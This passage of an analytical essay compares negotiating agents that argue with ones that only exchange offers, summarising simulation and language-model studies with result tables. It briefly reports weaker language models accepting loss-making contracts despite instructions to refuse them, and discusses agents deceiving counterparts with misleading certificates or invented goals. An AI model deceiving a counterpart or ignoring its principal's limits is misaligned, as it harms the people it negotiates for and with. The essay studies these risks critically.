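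Measured by the seller's profit alone, arguing helps in both cases, but the agreement rate improves only with the more expensive seller. Averaging only completed deals even makes the certificate appear to hurt the buyer, who averages 0.745 without it and 0.72 with it. The first average is higher only because it omits the failed negotiation. Counting that failure at 0.60 lowers the average to about 0.67.

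*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) judges a negotiating agent by whether it respects its own limit, how much it earns, and whether the two sides close the deals that would benefit both. Messages and computing time also matter, since arguing uses more of both in any single exchange than proposals alone.

The agents being compared should also start with the same private information, so that the arguing agents benefit only from what they manage to pass on. Suppose a researcher gives certificates to the arguing sellers and none to the others. The arguing sellers will do better, but a proposal-only buyer that already had the certificate from the laboratory would also accept 760 euros. The experiment would measure the value of the certificate rather than the ability to argue.

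Informing just one of the two parties in a negotiation causes a related problem, because information changes how agents bargain even if nobody argues. In the car purchase studied by Cosentino and colleagues, informing the seller didn't help the seller. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that language models facing a less informed opponent made final offers that were worse for themselves than when both sides had full information. The difference was 0.13 of the surplus for sellers and 0.21 for buyers. (The surplus is the total gain that the two sides can divide.)

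### When fixed beliefs rule out the best deal

Rahwan, Sonenberg and McBurney's *Bargaining and Argument-based Negotiation* formally describes what agents can lose by only exchanging offers. A deal's utility is the worth of the situation it leads to, minus the agent's costs. But an agent has to choose by *perceived* utility, which depends on what it believes the deal will lead to. The agent finds a deal acceptable if it expects at least as much utility from the deal as from acting alone.

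If neither agent changes its beliefs, they can only agree on a deal that both believe is acceptable. However skilfully they bargain, they can't reach a deal that would be better for both if either wrongly believes it is unacceptable. If no deal seems acceptable to both, the negotiation fails.

The paper's main example is a car buyer who values safety at 18 and cheap spare parts at 12, and for whom each thousand dollars of the price costs 1. He believes that a Volvo is safe and that a Toyota has cheap parts, and he knows nothing about Hondas:

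| Car and price | Perceived utility | Utility with the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo, $10,000 | 18 − 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Toyota, $10,000 | 12 − 10 = 2 | 18 + 12 − 10 = 20 |
| Honda, $8,000 | Unknown | 18 + 12 − 8 = 22 |

If the buyer and seller only exchanged offers, the buyer would end up with a Volvo. If the seller tells him that Toyotas do just as well in safety tests, he switches to the Toyota and gains 12. If he asks about the Honda and learns that it is safe and has cheap parts, he can score it, and he prefers it to the other two. The seller then mentions a new tax cut of $3,000 for locally made cars, which raises the Toyota's score to 23 and puts it ahead again.

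These exchanges change different beliefs. The buyer corrects his expectations of the Toyota, learns something he didn't know about the Honda, and finds out that the tax rules have changed. An agent can also discover that it doesn't know what a plan will achieve, as when a traveller realises that booking a ticket is not enough to get to Sydney. It then has to suspend judgement on the deal. An agent's ultimate goals stay fixed in this model, but it can adopt a new intermediate goal when it learns another way to achieve them, as the mirror agent did when it learned to use a screw.

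Rahwan and colleagues also prove that arguing can leave agents worse off. A lie can obviously do this. If Toyotas were in fact unsafe, the seller's claim would have moved the buyer from a car worth 8 to one worth 2. A true statement can also do harm when other relevant facts go unmentioned. Suppose there is also a $2,000 rebate on the Honda that nobody mentions, so the Honda is really worth 24 and the Toyota 23. Before hearing of the tax cut, the buyer correctly ranks the Honda first, at 22 against 20. Afterwards he wrongly ranks the Toyota first, at 23 against 22.

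The proofs show that both outcomes are possible. How often each occurs depends on what the agents get wrong and what they tell each other. Researchers have studied this with simulations.

### Thirty agents that owe each other services

Karunatillake, Jennings and colleagues (2009), in *Dialogue games that agents play within a society*, simulated 30 agents, each with 20 to 30 tasks. For each task an agent had to find another agent with enough skill and persuade it to help. Completing a task earned £1,000 on average. The agent seeking help first offered £1 and could raise its offer to £1 less than the task was worth. An agent with nothing else to do wanted at least £1,000 for its help, and a busy one wanted enough to cover the cost of breaking its existing agreement.

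So an agent could not get help with a task worth £800 by offering money alone. But the agents also had roles, like student and supervisor, and some roles obliged them to provide services to others. An agent that refused a service it owed paid a penalty. If the penalty was £400, an offer of £799 was worth £1,199 to that agent, so it accepted. The researchers call these rights and duties *social influences*, and an agent could use them much like extra money.

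The researchers then hid some of the roles. An agent that didn't know it owed a service would refuse the £799 and pay no penalty. The requesting agent, which expected £400 and received nothing, could tell that they disagreed about the facts. What happened next depended on the strategy:

| Strategy | What the requesting agent does |
|---|---|
| No arguing | Claims the penalty and takes whatever it gets |
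| Arguing about the penalty | Compares reasons with the other agent if the penalty is too low |
| Arguing after the last refusal | Asks why its final offer failed |
| Arguing after the first refusal | Asks why its first offer failed |
| Selective arguing | Asks after the first refusal, but hides facts that would cost it more than they bring in |
| Trading current rights | Asks after the first refusal and, if all offers fail, gives up a right it can't use at that time in return for a stronger claim to the service it needs |
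| Trading future rights | Does the same with a right connected to a less valuable later task |

Karunatillake and colleagues measured the total earnings of the society and the number of messages, averaged over 30 runs.

**Imperfect knowledge.** Earnings fell as the researchers hid more roles, but they fell more slowly if the agents argued. In one setting, the agents began with 60% of the information about their roles. Those that argued knew about 90% by the end, while the others still knew 60%. With half the information missing, agents that argued sent 294,322 negotiation messages, about 12% fewer than the 335,424 sent by agents that didn't. The arguments themselves added only about 0.2%. An agent that had learned of a duty could take it into account in every later negotiation, so fewer requests failed.

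The two strategies performed equally well when the agents knew everything and when they knew nothing about their roles. Agents that knew everything had nothing to argue about, and agents that knew nothing never started an argument because they didn't notice when another agent had neglected a duty.

Arguing was most useful when agents had few rights. As the researchers raised the number of roles from 3 to 20, the advantage shrank until it was significant only when around 80% to 90% of the information was missing. If an agent with many rights overlooks one, it can usually get help by using another.

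Agents earned about the same whether they asked for reasons after the first refusal, after the last, or only when disputing a penalty, but they sent the fewest messages when they asked after the first refusal. The reply might show that the other agent lacked the skill, so raising the offer was pointless, or it might give the price that agent would accept, so the requester could offer it next.

Agents that argued after the first refusal completed 61.5% of their tasks. This rose to 69.4% when they could also trade current rights and to 71.9% when they could trade future ones. Without trading, the agents sent 112,164 messages. They sent 10.1% fewer when they could trade current rights and 13.8% fewer when they could trade future ones.

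These are some of the most detailed measurements of arguing agents, but the comparison favoured arguing. When two agents disagreed about a role, they could use a built-in check to find out whether the disputed premise was true. Agents that didn't argue had no such check, so some of the gain may come from the check rather than the exchange of reasons. The researchers also tested failures of the check, and the society still earned more than without arguing even when 80% of disputes remained unresolved. But a failed check only left a dispute open and never settled it in favour of the wrong agent. The agents also didn't try to deceive each other.

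The number of messages that early arguing saves depends partly on how the agents bid. An agent that starts at £1 wastes many messages when the other agent is idle, owes it nothing and wants at least £1,000. A better bidding rule would save some of these messages without any arguments. The gain from trading rights doesn't require arguments either, because proposal-only agents could make the same trades if the protocol listed rights among the issues.

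Selective arguing slightly reduced the society's earnings and increased the number of messages, especially when the agents knew little. This is a good reason for whoever runs such a society to encourage openness. But the researchers measured total earnings, so the results don't show that openness benefits each member. A supervisor may still gain by keeping quiet about what he owes a student.

### Asking what the other side wants

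In *An empirical study of interest-based negotiation*, Pasquier, Hollands and colleagues (2010) tested a simpler kind of arguing. Their agents bargain first. If that fails, one asks what goal the other needs the goods for and may suggest a cheaper way to achieve it, which the researchers call *reframing*.

In one example, a customer will pay at most 250 dollars to rent a car, and the agency wants at least 300, so no sequence of offers can close the gap. But the agency asks why he wants the car and learns that he is going to a conference in Sydney. He had not known that flights were so cheap, and the agency sells him a plane ticket for 250 dollars.

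In the simulations, each agent misjudged the value of the other's goods by anything from −70% to +70%. The researchers ran the same problems with bargaining alone and with reframing added, for a total of 168,200 negotiations in each of three scenarios. On average, reframing had these effects:

| Scenario | Agent | Extra goals achieved per 100 negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the buyer has a goal | Buyer | 2.2 |
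| Both have goals, but only one can suggest alternatives | The one that receives suggestions | 4.2 |
| | The one that makes them | 0.2 |
| Both have goals and can suggest alternatives | Both together | 8.1 |

Agents that would have reached their goals anyway usually did so more cheaply. The averages are small partly because they include many cases in which reframing could not help. When both agents overestimated the other's goods, they offered too much, so the first round of bargaining succeeded and neither asked questions. Buyers that underestimated the seller's goods achieved 4.3 more goals per 100 negotiations. The paper also reports a gain of 13.4 when both sides underestimated, but this doesn't fit the other figures, because it would mean that reframing did harm in the remaining cases, and the researchers found no such harm to buyers.

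When both agents had goals, helping the other agent could leave the helper worse off. In the scenario where only one agent made suggestions, that agent achieved 1.8 fewer goals per 100 negotiations if it overestimated the other's goods and the other underestimated its goods. An agent gave up a plan after each failed round of bargaining, but one that received a useful suggestion could reconsider all its plans. The agent making suggestions therefore sometimes ran out of plans while its partner still had several to try.

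This rule also makes the comparison with bargaining alone harder to interpret. Each agent had four plans, which makes 16 possible pairs, but agents that only bargained tried at most four of them, while agents that could also reframe were able to try more. The researchers could have separated the value of the suggestions from the value of extra attempts by letting the bargaining-only agents try all 16 pairs. Extra attempts would have made no difference for the car rental, because the customer would still have thought flying was too expensive.

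Reframing increased the number of messages, whereas arguing reduced it in the society of 30 agents, probably because those agents negotiated many times and could reuse what they had learned. Pasquier and colleagues studied pairs that negotiated over a single set of goals, so the extra messages needed to ask questions were spread over fewer deals.

### Promising something next time

An agent can also settle the current negotiation with a promise about a later one. In an example from *Negotiating using rewards* (Ramchurn, Sierra and colleagues, 2007), a buyer wants a red car at a price the dealer can't accept. The dealer offers a blue one and promises at least 10% off the price of its yearly service. The promise rules out part of the price range in their next negotiation, which should make that negotiation shorter too.

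The researchers had pairs of agents negotiate twice over four issues, with the second negotiation taking place only if the first succeeded. Some agents used standard bargaining tactics. Others used the same tactics and attached promises, or requests for promises, to their offers. A further group used a new tactic that chose offers and promises together, looking for concessions that were worth more to the other side than they cost. The utilities in the table are totals for both agents over the two negotiations:

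| Agents | Offers per agreement | Success rate | Utility per agreement | Utility, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tactics | 547 | 87% | 1.84 | 1.60 |
| Standard tactics with promises | 58 | 99% | 1.90 | 1.88 |
| New tactic with promises | 26 | 100% | 2.02 | 2.02 |

The paper's headline figure is a 26% improvement in utility, from 1.60 to 2.02, which includes the benefit of fewer failed negotiations. The agreements themselves were about 10% better. Part of that gain comes from choosing offers more carefully, which an agent could do without making promises. The middle row better shows the effect of promises, which raised the utility of an agreement by only about 3% but cut the number of offers by almost 90%.

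In these simulations, promises mainly helped agents to agree sooner and more often. But the agents had to keep their promises. If they could break them, a careful agent would value a promise less, and the gains would probably shrink. The joint totals also don't show how the two sides shared the benefit. When Ramchurn and colleagues gave one agent a much higher target than the other, its utility rose and its partner's fell sharply, although they still reached agreement.

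### Language models with and without free text

The simulations all used agents with hand-written rules. For language-model agents, researchers can compare negotiations where the models may write to each other to negotiations where they may only send numbers.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, did this as part of a study of 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment within ten rounds. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. The researchers also calculated how ideal bargainers would behave, using a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, an equilibrium in which each side also updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. With free text allowed, the results were:

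| Negotiators | Agreement | Rounds | Share of possible surplus | Same, after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Middle group | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Least capable models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| Calculated equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |

The models found nearly all the available gains but took more than twice as many rounds as the ideal bargainers. The last column shows results if each round of delay reduces a deal's value to the two sides by 10% to 60%, depending on the condition. That reduction is severe for software that can finish a round in seconds, and the researchers describe it as a stress test.

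In 19.2% of negotiations, the least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side, despite instructions to refuse such contracts. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the most capable models. Liang and Xu recommend that a program check the profit of every contract, at least for weaker models.

The researchers repeated 2,160 negotiations without free text. The main patterns in efficiency and reliability stayed the same, but the division of the surplus changed. Removing the text raised the buyer's share from 41.9% to 51.3% when GPT-5-mini played both sides, but shifted the division towards the seller with Google's two stronger models. The text therefore didn't consistently favour buyers or sellers.

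*Used Car Salesbots?* found even less effect for GPT-5.2. Removing the text changed the price significantly in only one tested condition, when the buyer lacked information. Models trained to bargain with text depended on it more. One trained seller without full information closed a deal in 63% of negotiations with text and in 2.5% without it. Without text, a trained buyer lost nearly all its price advantage. These drops show that the two models had learned to rely on messages, but not that text makes for a better negotiator, because a model trained from the start to send only offers might have done as well.

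People may not need text for simple bargaining either. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), buyers and sellers could both gain from any price between $225,000 and $235,000. People still settled at around $230,000 when they could exchange only offers. As buyers, people opened near the middle of the range, whereas all four language models opened at the bottom, $225,000.

There is still no clean comparison between language-model agents that argue and agents that only make proposals. In the tests with and without text, the models could make claims but had no evidence that the opponent could check. A buyer could write that demand was low, but it had an obvious reason to say so. These experiments therefore measure the effect of conversation, most of which is cheap talk. Comparisons with a calculated equilibrium or a rule-based agent don't isolate the effect of argument either, because a language model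 also chooses its offers differently. A better test would compare the same model, given the same private facts, when it sends only offers, offers with text, and offers with text and evidence. The researchers would report failed negotiations, loss-making deals and computing costs along with each side's utility.

### Reasons to stay with proposals

The simulations support a case against arguing. In the society of 30, agents that already knew the facts gained nothing from it, and agents with plenty of other ways to get help gained little. A factory that reorders the same screws every month from the same catalogue is in a similar position. Arguments are more likely to help a company negotiating over a pump whose coating is uncertain, but even then the company has several reasons to hesitate before using them.

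A proposal-only agent is easier to predict. Its designer can calculate the worst deal it will accept and trace any decision to a rule and a number. An agent that considers arguments may change its limit during the talks, and the weaker language models sometimes ignored their limits. A designer can regain much of this predictability by letting arguments change only the agent's credences and leaving the decision to a program. The pump buyer's limit is 712 + 144c euros, so it would pay at most 856 euros even if the seller made it completely certain of the coating. However, fixed rules fail when somebody asks about something outside them, as Bădică and colleagues point out about older knowledge-based systems.

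Privacy is a stronger objection. The agents that asked for reasons early needed fewer messages partly because the other side revealed its lowest price. That was harmless in a study of the society's total earnings, but a real seller would lose the chance to get more. Reframing reveals less, because agents disclose their goals but keep their valuations secret. Still, a supplier that learns why a customer urgently needs something may raise the price. Proposals also reveal information, since an opponent can study an agent's concessions, but the agent has more control over how much it reveals.

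Whether arguing is worthwhile depends on the size of the deal. At a fixed price of 760 euros, a buyer that ignores arguments gets a deal it values at 0.60. A buyer that asks for a certificate expects to see one with probability 0.2, and would then value the deal at 0.684. Its expected value is 0.2 × 0.684 + 0.8 × 0.60, or about 0.617. The gain is worth about 13 euros to this buyer, so it should ask if reading and checking the certificate costs less than that. For a box of screws, the possible gain could easily be smaller than the cost of the extra work. Time can matter as well. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* gave language models 90 seconds for each call and a limited number of retries, after which they forfeited that day's negotiation. Arguing takes less work in repeated dealings, because a buyer that has established which pumps the certificate covers doesn't have to ask again.

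Manipulation is probably the best reason for caution. If the pump has no coating and the certificate is misleading, the buyer may pay up to 827 euros for a pump worth only 0.456 to it. Without the certificate, it would have paid at most 741 euros and received a value of 0.564. Pasquier and colleagues list other tricks that reframing allows, such as inventing a goal or recommending an alternative that doesn't work. They found no case in which an agent could easily calculate that it would gain by cheating, but they could not prove that honesty was the best strategy.

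A buyer that ignores all arguments avoids these losses but also misses the good deals that only evidence can reveal. The expected gain of 13 euros already allows for a 5% chance that an uncoated pump comes with a misleading certificate. Agents can also deceive through proposals, as Anna did when she pretended to want Bart's bananas. An agent can choose to accept only some kinds of argument. For instance, it could consider certificates that it can check with the laboratory and ignore unsupported claims and appeals to sympathy.
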